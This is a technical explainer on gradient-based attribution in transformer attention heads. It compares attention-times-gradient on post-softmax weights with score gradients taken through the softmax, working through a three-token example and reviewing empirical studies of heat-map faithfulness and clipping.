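# Gradient attribution in attention: post-softmax weights or pre-softmax scores

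## What are attention scores and attention weights, and what is attributed to them?

A transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, uses attention to move information from one position in a text to another. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Every layer has many attention heads running in parallel, which update the vector at one position using the vectors at other positions. For each token, a head computes a number called the attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Gradient attribution methods use derivatives of a model's output to estimate how much each part of the computation contributed to it. Researchers apply these methods to attention to find out which tokens a prediction depended on. They can take derivatives with respect to either the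 weights or the scores, and the choice can change how much credit a token gets and even whether that credit is positive or negative.

### Inside one head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most models still use. Suppose a head is updating the vector at the last position of a text. It multiplies that vector by a learned matrix, which gives a query q. It multiplies the vector of every token j by two other learned matrices, which gives a key k_j and a value v_j. The key is for matching against the query, and the value holds the content that the head will copy. The score of token j is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length d:

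s_j = q · k_j / √d

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

o = Σ_j α_j v_j

Another learned matrix maps o to the dimension of the model's vectors, and the model adds the result to the vector at the query position.

If a head attends to three tokens with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. If only the third score rises, from 0 to 0.69, the exponentials become 7, 2 and 2, and the weights become 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. Tokens 1 and 2 lose weight although their scores did not change. In general, adding Δ to a score multiplies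 that token's weight by e^Δ, and then all the weights are rescaled by the same factor so that they sum to one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this rule to work out how injected changes inside a model shift what its heads attend to.

Dividing by √d affects the gradients. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so unscaled scores would have had a standard deviation of 8. They suspected that scores this large push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small, so they scaled the scores down. They also masked some scores, setting them to minus infinity so that a position in the text generator could not draw on later ones. A masked token's weight is exactly zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one.

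Names and symbols for these quantities vary between papers. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, use "score" for the softmax's input and "weight" for its output, but they write the weights as s. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call the softmax's output "attention scores". Comparing two formulas therefore requires checking whether each one uses the softmax's input or its output.

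### What an attribution measures

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that gives each feature's contribution to a prediction relative to a baseline input. The baseline is needed because people judge whether something is a cause by considering what would have happened without it. A neural network has no built-in way to represent a missing feature, so somebody has to choose the baseline. The usual choice for image models is a black image. For text, it is a vector of zeros in place of a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input.

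The gradient is the rate at which the output z changes when one variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In language models, z is usually a logit, the number a model assigns to a candidate next token before converting these numbers to probabilities, or the difference between two tokens' logits. For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient, and the coefficient times the input is the amount that input adds to the prediction. By analogy, Sundararajan and colleagues treat the product of gradient and input as a reasonable starting point for deep networks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and its product with the input as an estimate of importance.

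That multiplication implies a baseline of zero, since gradient times x estimates what happens when x drops to zero. Zero is a sensible baseline for an attention weight, because the head copies nothing from a token with zero weight. It is not a sensible baseline for a score, since token 3 above has a score of 0 and still receives a tenth of the weight. Jantsch and colleagues give the softmax's positive outputs at zero inputs as one reason why a naive linear treatment of it is unstable. A token's absence corresponds to a score of minus infinity, and a gradient cannot be multiplied by an infinite step.

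Gradients can also miss an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so any attribution that multiplies by it is also zero, even though x accounts for the entire output relative to a baseline of x = 0.

Researchers settle such a case by intervening, which means changing the quantity and running the model again. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect as the chosen measure of the model's behaviour after the replacement, minus the same measure on the original prompt. Ferrando and colleagues list other replacements: zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from a run with noise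 added to the input. They warn that zeros and noise can push a model into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. Different replacements can give different answers, so a weight's importance is defined only relative to a chosen replacement.

Researchers keep returning to gradients because each intervention needs its own run of the model, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each intervention by multiplying the gradient at an activation by the difference between its value on the other prompt and its value on this one. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to do this for every activation in the model. The quality of each estimate depends only on how closely it matches the effect of that specific intervention.

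### Two routes and four places to stop

A token can affect a head's output through its value, which is what the head copies, or through its key, which together with the query sets how much the head copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis of small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this separation. They call the part that computes the weights the QK circuit (query and key) and the part that carries content the OV circuit (output and value). In one of their thought experiments, the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again using the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. Their models have only attention layers and no normalization, so all the nonlinearity is in the weights, and the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Frozen attention, which treats the weights as constants,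 starts from the same observation.

For a small change anywhere upstream, the product rule splits the change in the head's output into these two routes:

change in o = Σ_j α_j (change in v_j) + Σ_j (change in α_j) v_j

A backward pass starts from z and computes gradients in the reverse order of the model's operations. When it reaches the head, it has computed the vector u, the gradient of z with respect to the head's output o. From there it can continue to any of four places.

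1. The values, with the weights frozen. The gradient for v_j is α_j u, and only the copying route counts. Several positions may use the same value, in which case their gradients add up.
2. The weights. The derivative of z with respect to α_j, holding the other weights fixed, is the weight gradient g_j = u · v_j. It is a single number per token, and it is large when the token's value points in the direction that raises z.
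3. The scores. The derivative of z with respect to s_j, holding the other scores fixed, is the score gradient h_j. It involves the weight gradients of all the tokens, because moving one score moves every weight.
4. The query and the keys. The key k_j receives h_j q / √d, and the query receives the sum of h_j k_j / √d over all tokens. From here the pass continues into the earlier layers that produced them.

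*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives each of these steps, but for the training loss instead of an output logit, so the signs have the opposite meaning, and a positive gradient marks something that increases the error. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) presents the gradients with respect to values, weights and scores as parts of one exact calculation. All three are exact derivatives, but they differ in which variable changes and what stays fixed.

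Stopping at the weights is different from freezing them. A method that freezes the weights ignores the second sum in the equation above. A method that stops at the weights reads off g_j, the coefficient in that sum, but doesn't explain why the weight is as large as it is. To do that, the pass has to go through the softmax, which is the only path from a weight to the queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues send their signal down the value, query and key paths separately and add the results with mixing coefficients that sum to one, so the user sets the balance between copying and selecting.

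### Saturated and diffuse heads

For a given query, a head is saturated when it puts nearly all its weight on one token, and diffuse when it spreads its weight over many. Saturation is the flat part of the function in the earlier example. With two tokens, a lead of 5 in the scores gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.993, and a lead of 6 gives it 0.998, so a whole unit of score moves the weight by less than half a percentage point. Kramár and colleagues note that when one key varies and the rest stay fixed, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, and a straight line fits this curve badly if either end of the change lies on a flat part.

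The common measure of how evenly a head spreads its weight is entropy, −Σ_j α_j ln α_j, which is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a study of image models, divides by ln n to get a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models contain both heads that concentrate their weight and heads that spread it widely. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes a head that, when the current token is a question word, puts 98.5% of its weight on the question mark on average. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, that typically give no single word more than 10%. In BERT's last layer, the weights from the special token at the start of the input had an average entropy of 3.89, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens.

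Saturation depends on both the head and the query. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy for each query and found that the pattern differs between heads and contexts, with entropy staying close to zero throughout in some heads. A high weight also doesn't show that the head mattered for the output, since the value it copied may have no effect on z.

### The three-token head

There are usually more layers between a head and the model's output, and they are not linear. A large change in the head's output would therefore change the vector u as well, and g_j would no longer describe the value's effect. The linear readout assumption is that z changes linearly with the head's output, so u is the same everywhere. Under this assumption, g_j is the effect of the value v_j on the output per unit of weight, for large changes as well as small ones. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for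 a head's direct effect on a logit. In it, each token contributes its weight times a fixed number, which is g_j here and depends on the token's vector, the head's matrices and the candidate word. The assumption is nearly exact for a head in the last layer and becomes less accurate the more layers lie above the head.

With a linear readout, three weights and three weight gradients are enough to describe a head completely for one query. The head from the earlier example, with its weight gradients filled in, looks like this:

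| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score s_j | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Weight α_j | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight gradient g_j | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Ignoring what the rest of the model adds, the output is z = 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.5. The entropy of the weights is 0.80 out of a maximum of 1.10, so the head is neither saturated nor fully diffuse. Tokens 1 and 2 raise the output, and token 3 lowers it.

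Token 2's value raises z, and the head copied some of it. But raising token 2's score would take weight mostly from token 1, whose value raises z twice as much per unit of weight. Should token 2's attribution be positive because of what the head copied from it, or negative because of the weight it takes from token 1?

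## How are attention-times-gradient heat maps made, and what do they show?

Attention-times-gradient multiplies each token's attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Token 2 therefore gets a positive attribution, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for what the head copied from it. This number doesn't include the effect of token 2 taking weight from token 1, because g_j is computed with the other weights held fixed. Researchers usually draw the products as a heat map over the words of a text or the regions of an image.

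### From weights to a heat map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input and keep the attention weights of every head.
2. Choose an output z to explain, such as the logit of the predicted class, and run a backward pass to get the derivative of z with respect to each weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its derivative.
4. Combine the heads, usually by averaging, and then the layers, and draw the result over the input.

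The three-token head gives products of 1.4, 0.2 and −0.1. They add up to the output z, 1.5, because the example assumes a linear readout. For the same reason, each product is exactly what z would lose if that weight alone were set to zero. In a deep network the products only approximate these losses, but their sum over one head is still exactly u · o, the dot product of the head's output and the gradient that reaches it, because g_j = u · v_j.

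The output chosen in step 2 affects the map. Suppose a classifier's value for some token raises the logits of all classes by the same amount. A map for one class's logit gives that token credit, but a map for the same class's probability does not, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

### How the method developed

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used the product to test whether attention weights reveal what a text classifier relied on. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews. In each model, an attention layer condensed the text into one vector, which was the input to a linear classifier, so the linear readout assumption holds exactly for the logits. Serrano and Smith differentiated the probability of the predicted class and ranked the words or sentences in four ways: at random, by weight, by gradient,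 and by gradient times weight. They removed items from the top of each ranking until the model's predicted class changed, so a better ranking needs fewer removals.

Ranking by weight did better than chance but clearly worse than either ranking that used gradients. In ten of the 16 models that had an encoder (layers that mix information between words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the weight ranking on more than half of the test examples. Ranking by the product often took only slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone, so most of the useful information was in the gradient. After each removal, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, so that the classifier wouldn't receive vectors smaller than any in training. This rescaling changes the other weights too, so their test doesn't match what g_j measures.

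A gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, and the output may have levelled off there. Hao and colleagues dealt with this in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) by averaging the gradient while they scaled all the weights in a layer up from zero:

attribution of token j = α_j × (average of g_j as the weights go from 0 to their actual values)

Averaging the gradient changes nothing on the three-token head, because g_j is constant under a linear readout. It helps with a function like 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the plain product is zero. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the function's full increase over that interval. The method needs several backward passes instead of one. The scaled weights also sum to less than one, which never happens when the model runs normally, so part of the average comes from states the model does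 not enter. Hao and colleagues used these attributions to decide which heads to prune, to draw trees of interactions between words, and to construct inputs that make a model fail.

Neither approach follows a token through several layers. By the last layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so credit for a position in that layer is not yet credit for the word that stood there at the input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep a table R whose entry for a pair of positions records how much the second has contributed to the first. At the start R is the identity matrix I, because each position contains only its own token. Each layer then updates it:

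Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

Here A is the table of a head's weights, with one row per query. ∇A holds the gradients for those weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the old R accounts for the skip connection, which adds a layer's result to the vector already there. After two layers, R is I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. The last term covers indirect routes. For example, if token 2 gets a credit of 0.3 at the final position in layer 2, and token 1 gets a credit of 0.2 at token 2's position in layer 1, then token 1 gets another 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at the final position. The heat map is one row of R, usually the row for the position that the classifier reads.

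The numbers in this row no longer add up to z, so the chained map is best read as a ranking of the tokens. The gradient for a layer 1 weight already includes the effect of layer 2, and the update rule then multiplies by layer 2's products again. Doubling every logit in the model would double the direct terms and quadruple the two-step terms, which could reorder the tokens even though the model's ranking of the classes stays the same.

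*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced an earlier method that multiplied the gradient by a relevance value instead of the attention weight. The relevance came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Replacing relevance with the weight made the method easier to implement and extended it to models in which text attends to images. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) went back to relevance but restricted it to heads that follow grammatical relations, such as a verb and its subject, and heads that attend to a fixed relative position.

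### Heat maps for images and charts

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so the same procedure gives a heat map over the image. Vision-language models put image patches and words into a single sequence. Dong and Crisan (*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, 2025) applied the method to four open models that answer questions about charts. For each word in the question, they multiplied the attention weights by the positive part of the gradient, summed the products over heads and a chosen range of layers, and overlaid the image-patch values on the chart.

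One question asked for the average internet speed in Japan, as shown in a bar chart. ChartGemma, a model trained further on chart questions, answered correctly, and its map was brightest around Japan's bar. The other three models answered incorrectly, and their maps highlighted the words "speed" and "Japan" in the chart's labels but no particular bar. When another question asked which city's metro system had the most stations, ChartGemma answered Beijing, but its map was strongest on Shanghai, the correct answer.

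Several choices in this procedure affect what the maps mean. A generated answer has no single class logit, so Dong and Crisan took as z the sum of the highest logits at every position in the sequence. A patch can therefore appear important because it raised a prediction somewhere other than in the answer. They added layers instead of multiplying them because they judged by eye that the sums brought out more interesting features. They found that a single layer, the thirteenth in ChartGemma, usually gave the clearest maps, and they describe interpreting the maps as "more of an art than a science".

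Their software also has an option that mixes scores and weights by replacing the weight in the product with the sigmoid of the score, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1. The three-token head would then have 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50 in place of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores wouldn't change the softmax weights but would push every sigmoid above 0.99. The sigmoid maps highlighted more of the image and were noisier on charts, so Dong and Crisan mostly used the softmax weights.

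### Keeping only the positive part

Most of these methods set negative products to zero. Since attention weights are never negative, this is the same as setting negative gradients to zero before multiplying. The three-token head then gives 1.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.6 instead of 1.5. Token 3 now looks the same as a token that had no effect.

Clipping before averaging can also make a token appear to support the output when it doesn't. Suppose one head's product for a token is 0.3 and another's is −0.3. Their signed average is zero, which is right if the two effects cancel, but clipping first gives 0.15. Chefer and colleagues clip first, and the only reason they give in the 2021 paper is that they are following their earlier method, where they kept only positive values to resemble positive relevance.

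In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (May 2026), Cui, Fan and Chen asked why positive gradients had become standard. They compared three versions of the chained method on vision transformers, using the positive gradient, the absolute gradient (its size without its sign) and the full signed gradient. The absolute gradient didn't distinguish between classes. For an image of an elephant and one of a snail, its maps covered the recognisable object and ignored the background, whichever class Cui and colleagues asked about. They think these maps show what the network extracts before the classifier decides between classes.

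The complete gradient did well on images that contained two classes. It gave positive values to the animal in question and negative values to the other, while the positive-only maps often gave some credit to both. It did badly on images with a single object. Cui and colleagues argue that all the classes then depend on the same region, so the gradient has no other object to point towards and its direction is an uninterpretable blend of 999 competing classes. The maps improved when they added a second object to the image. There may also be a simpler cause. The chained method multiplies tables from different layers, and two negative entries multiply to a positive one, so a token can gain credit from two effects that each counted against the output. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

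Taking the difference between two logits as z also worked on single-object images. The map then shows which patches favour one class over the other. Cui and colleagues tried this on a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird) that the model classified as a bald eagle. The map showed the bird's white head counting towards "kite". When they checked the training images, they found many bald eagles in the kite category.

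They also compared the versions on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, attaching a picture of zebras to each one as a second class. When they masked patches from the highest attribution down, the complete and positive versions performed about equally. When they masked from the lowest attribution up, the complete version did clearly better. It had given the zebra patches the most negative values, so masking removed them first, which initially improved recognition of the original object. This is good evidence that the negative values carry information, but weaker evidence that complete gradients make better maps in general, because the attached zebras guaranteed that every image had something for the negative values to mark.

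### Does the sign match what happens when a token goes?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of a token's attribution matches its effect on the model's confidence. They removed the token with the largest absolute attribution and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. Confidence should fall if the attribution was positive and rise if it was negative, and the opposite result is a violation. They ran the test on nine attribution methods, six tasks and nine datasets. To reduce the influence of any one way of removing a token, they averaged over three: deleting it, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

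Violations were most common for raw attention weights, which are always positive and cannot mark a token as counting against the prediction. To find out which part of the gradient helps, Liu and colleagues measured the share of violations for four versions on reviews from Yelp, news articles from AG News and questions about images from VQA 2.0:

| Attribution | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
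| Weight only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The top row shows that on Yelp, removing the token with the highest weight made the model more confident in 31% of cases. Adding only the sign of the gradient keeps the same token and about halves the violations. Using the full gradient reduces them much further because it selects tokens with a steep slope, and a steep slope is less likely than a shallow one to have the wrong sign.

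The Yelp and AG News results also indicate how much clipping can lose. The text classifiers have one attention layer, so taking the absolute value of the gradient can change the top token's sign but not which token ranks first. On Yelp, removing the top token raised the model's confidence in 15% of cases. The signed version gave this token the wrong sign in only 2% of cases, so it correctly gave it a negative value in at least 13%. Clipping would have deleted the map's largest entry in magnitude in those cases. On AG News, the corresponding figure is at least 4%.

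Attention-times-gradient violated the test about 14 percentage points more often on transformers than on the simpler models, and adding nonlinear layers to the simpler models raised violations for almost every method. This is consistent with the linear readout assumption weakening with depth. On transformers, the chained method of Chefer and colleagues did better than the plain product, which Liu and colleagues took from the last layer only. The chained method also clips, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining.

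The test checks only one token per input, so a map could get every other token wrong and still pass. Removing a word from the input also changes every layer, whereas a weight gradient describes a change to one weight in one head. Even so, the test caught errors that two standard measures of whether a map finds important tokens missed. On two of the image-question models, raw attention had about 40% violations yet scored as well as or better than attention-times-gradient on those measures.

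### When every map comes back blank

The method can also fail because of how a library implements attention. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues compared attribution methods on a detector of AI-generated product photographs. They implemented one of these methods, the relevance-chaining approach of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, as the positive part of gradient times attention. It produced a blank map for each of the 100 test images.

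The backward pass returned no gradient for the attention weights in any of the 24 layers of the detector's image encoder. The software had computed the weights it returned to the user on a separate path from the one that produced the model's output. Changing these weights could not have changed the output, so they had no gradient. A common check did not reveal this because the returned weights came from differentiable operations, and so carried the flag that marks a tensor (an array of numbers) as part of a differentiable computation.

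Fast attention routines often compute and apply the weights in one step without exposing them, so a library that returns weights may have to recompute them. Kuturin and colleagues propose fixing this with a hook, a small function that captures the weights inside the attention layer as the model uses them, but they did not try it. In an earlier run of the method on another version of their detector, the brightest point of the map fell inside the edited part of the photograph 40% of the time, so success on one set-up does not guarantee success on another.

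They noticed the problem because their code rejected blank maps as invalid. Many scripts would replace a missing gradient with zeros and continue. A blank map can also be correct, because clipping sets every product to zero if all of them are negative. Code should therefore check the gradients before multiplying or clipping, and stop if any layer's gradient is missing.

A more direct test is to set one large weight to zero inside the hook and run the model again. If the logits are identical to the last digit, the weights are probably a copy that the model never used. Changing a weight slightly also checks the size of its gradient. In the three-token head, raising token 2's weight from 0.20 to 0.21 and leaving the others alone should raise z by 0.01, since the gradient with respect to that weight is 1.

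The identity from the start of the section gives another check without extra runs. For each head and query, the unclipped products α_j g_j should add up to u · o. If they don't, the weights and gradients probably come from different computations, for example because the library averaged the weights over heads before returning them.

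## What changes when the gradient goes back through the softmax?

Attention-times-gradient uses g_j, which measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Nothing earlier in the network can make such a change, because raising one score lowers every other weight. The score gradient h_j includes the effect of lowering the other weights. For token 2 of the three-token head, this effect is large enough to turn a positive attribution negative.

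### Deriving the score gradient

Write S for the sum of the exponentials, so that α_j = exp(s_j) / S. Raising s_j increases both the numerator and S at the rate exp(s_j), and the quotient rule gives

∂α_j/∂s_j = α_j − α_j² = α_j(1 − α_j)

For any other token k, only S changes:

∂α_k/∂s_j = −α_k α_j

Every other token therefore loses weight in proportion to the weight it already has, and the losses add up to exactly what token j gains. The chain rule multiplies each of these changes by the matching weight gradient and adds them up:

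h_j = g_j α_j(1 − α_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k α_k α_j

Taking out the common factor α_j and moving the leftover term −α_j g_j into the sum gives

h_j = α_j(g_j − Σ_k α_k g_k) = α_j(g_j − ḡ)

The average weight gradient ḡ in the three-token head is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient g_j | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| g_j − ḡ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Attention-times-gradient α_j g_j | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
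| Score gradient h_j | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Per unit of score, raising token 2's score adds 0.16 to its own weight and takes 0.14 from token 1 and 0.02 from token 3. The output gains 0.16 from token 2, loses 0.28 from token 1, and gains 0.02 from token 3, whose weight gradient is negative, for a net change of −0.10. The gradient also changes sign for any other token whose weight gradient is positive but below the attention-weighted average.

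Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves the same formula for the gradient of a training loss and connects it to reinforcement learning, where the advantage of an action is how much better it does than the average action under the current policy. If attending to a token is the action and g_j is its reward, then g_j − ḡ is the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues use "advantage" in the same sense.

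Litman's version also divides the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, which divides the gradient by τ too. This matters when code records the dot product of query and key before dividing it by √d. With d = 64, the recorded numbers are 8 times larger than the scores, and their gradients are one eighth of h_j. Gradients taken before and after the division are therefore not comparable, although score times gradient is the same in both places.

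Software that already produces attention-times-gradient maps doesn't need another backward pass to get h_j. Since ḡ is the sum of the products for one head and query,

h_j = α_j g_j − α_j × (sum of all the products)

For token 2 this is 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.10. The formula needs the signed products, because clipping changes their sum.

### Comparing each token with its competitors

Because the weights sum to one, g_j equals Σ_k α_k g_j. Substituting this into the formula for h_j gives a sum over pairs of tokens:

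h_j = α_j Σ_k α_k(g_j − g_k)

Each term compares token j with one competitor. Token 2 loses 0.2 × 0.7 × (1 − 2) = −0.14 in the comparison with token 1 and gains 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.04 in the comparison with token 3. Token 1 gains the 0.14 that token 2 loses, plus 0.21 from its comparison with token 3, for a total of 0.35. Edin and colleagues use this form to study heads where several attended tokens have the same weight gradient, so the terms comparing them are all near zero.

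Grouping all the competitors together gives another version:

h_j = α_j(1 − α_j) × (g_j − the others' average weight gradient)

The first factor is the rate at which a token's weight responds to its own score, and it vanishes on saturated heads. The second is the change in output per unit of weight moved to token j from the other tokens. For token 2, the other tokens average 1.625, so the second factor is −0.625 and the product is 0.16 × (−0.625) = −0.10.

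The pairwise form holds for any softmax. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives it for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw heat maps for image classifiers. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes. A region that supports two classes equally cancels in the difference between their maps. In attention, the softmax is over tokens instead of classes, so a contribution that all the tokens share cancels.

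### What the softmax removes

Score gradients always sum to zero, however much the head contributes. The sum of α_j(g_j − ḡ) over the tokens is ḡ − ḡ, because the weights sum to one. In the example, the products α_j g_j add up to the output, 1.5, while the score gradients add up to 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.25 = 0. A map of h_j therefore can't show each token's share of a prediction. Unless all the score gradients are zero, some tokens must get negative values, even if every token's value raises the output.

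Adding a constant c to every weight gradient g_j also leaves the score gradient h_j unchanged, because ḡ rises by c too and the difference g_j − ḡ stays the same. But each product α_j g_j changes by α_j c. In the example, adding 3 to every weight gradient changes the products from 1.4, 0.2 and −0.1 to 3.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so token 3 now appears to support the output. The score gradients are still 0.35, −0.10 and −0.25.

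Such a constant appears when every value v_j contains the same vector w, because every weight gradient then includes the same amount u · w. The head adds w to the model's vector whatever it attends to, so w acts as a fixed bias. Attention-times-gradient divides the credit for this bias among the tokens in proportion to their weights, while h_j gives none of it to any token.

Going back through the softmax loses only the overall level of the weight gradients. The differences between them can still be recovered from the score gradients and the weights. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), a paper about how language models solve problems, includes a proof that the matrix of softmax derivatives maps only constant vectors to zero. In the example, dividing each score gradient h_j by its weight gives 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which differ from one another by the same amounts as the weight gradients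 2, 1 and −1.

Research on image classifiers has long debated whether to use "pre-softmax" or "post-softmax" gradients, but the labels mean something different there. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) compare the gradient of a class's logit with the gradient of its probability. Two trained networks can give identical probabilities while their logits differ by an amount that depends on the input but is the same for every class. Their probability gradients then agree, but their logit gradients may not. Partly for this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally favour post-softmax gradients, except for methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. A classifier's post-softmax gradient has passed back through the softmax, but in attention the backward pass reaches the post-softmax weights first, so the gradient there has not.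 Applying the advice to attention by its label would therefore pick the weights, when the gradient that has passed through the softmax is the one at the pre-softmax scores.

### Scores have no natural zero

Adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing else in the model changes. This is also why the h_j sum to zero, since their sum is the rate at which z changes when all the scores rise by the same amount.

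Real heads contain such constants. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) analyses a head that adds learned bias vectors to its queries and keys. Part of what these biases add to the scores is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. For example, adding a vector b to every key adds q · b / √d to every score for a query q, as long as nothing else changes the keys before the dot product. Two models that differ only in b would then give identical outputs on every prompt.

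The constant doesn't affect h_j, which depends only on the weights and the weight gradients. But researchers often want to multiply a gradient by its variable, as attention-times-gradient does, and the product s_j h_j changes with the constant. The table below shows these products for the three-token head with four constants, all of which give the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
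|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln α_j: −0.36, −1.61, −2.30 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Mean set to zero: 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Lowest set to zero: 1.95, 0.69, 0 | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.61 |
| ln α_j + 3: 2.64, 1.39, 0.70 | 0.93 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.61 |

Token 3 gets the highest attribution in the top row and the lowest in the bottom row. The attributions of tokens 1 and 2 change sign. The order of the tokens in a heat map of s_j h_j can therefore depend entirely on a number that has no effect on the model.

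The total is the same in every row (apart from rounding) because adding a constant c to every score changes it by c × Σ_j h_j = 0. *CLOOB* (2021), a paper on training models to match images with text, shows that multiplying the matrix of softmax derivatives by a vector on each side gives the covariance of the two vectors under the softmax weights. Here, the total is the covariance between the scores and the weight gradients. It is positive when the head gives its highest scores to the tokens whose values help most, and it equals the rate at which z rises when all the scores grow by the same factor. Multiplying the scores by 1.01, which makes the attention slightly more concentrated, raises z from 1.5 to about 1.506. So the total of s_j h_j is valid for the whole row of scores, but its division among the tokens is arbitrary.

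### Could a better baseline fix the product?

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found the same problem at the input of an image classifier. They took a network that recognised handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifted the pixels to between −1 and 0, and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. The two networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients, but gradient-times-input gave them different heat maps. An attention head allows a similar shift without a second network, because adding the same constant to all of a query's pre-softmax scores leaves its attention weights unchanged.

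Kindermans and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, as Hao and colleagues did for attention weights. With an all-zero baseline, the maps of the two networks still differed. With a black image as the baseline they matched, because black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data and so moved with the shift. But this baseline also failed when the shift was a checkered pattern instead of a uniform amount.

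Measuring each score from the lowest one, as in the third row of the table, is the counterpart of the black image. This removes the arbitrary constant, but it always gives the lowest-scoring token zero credit, even though that token (token 3) has the second-largest score gradient in size. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) instead subtracts the mean of each query's scores, for a different purpose. It defines one version with the mean over the tokens that the query can attend to and another with the mean over all positions in the text. The two versions differ by a constant for each query, so the products depend on which mean is subtracted.

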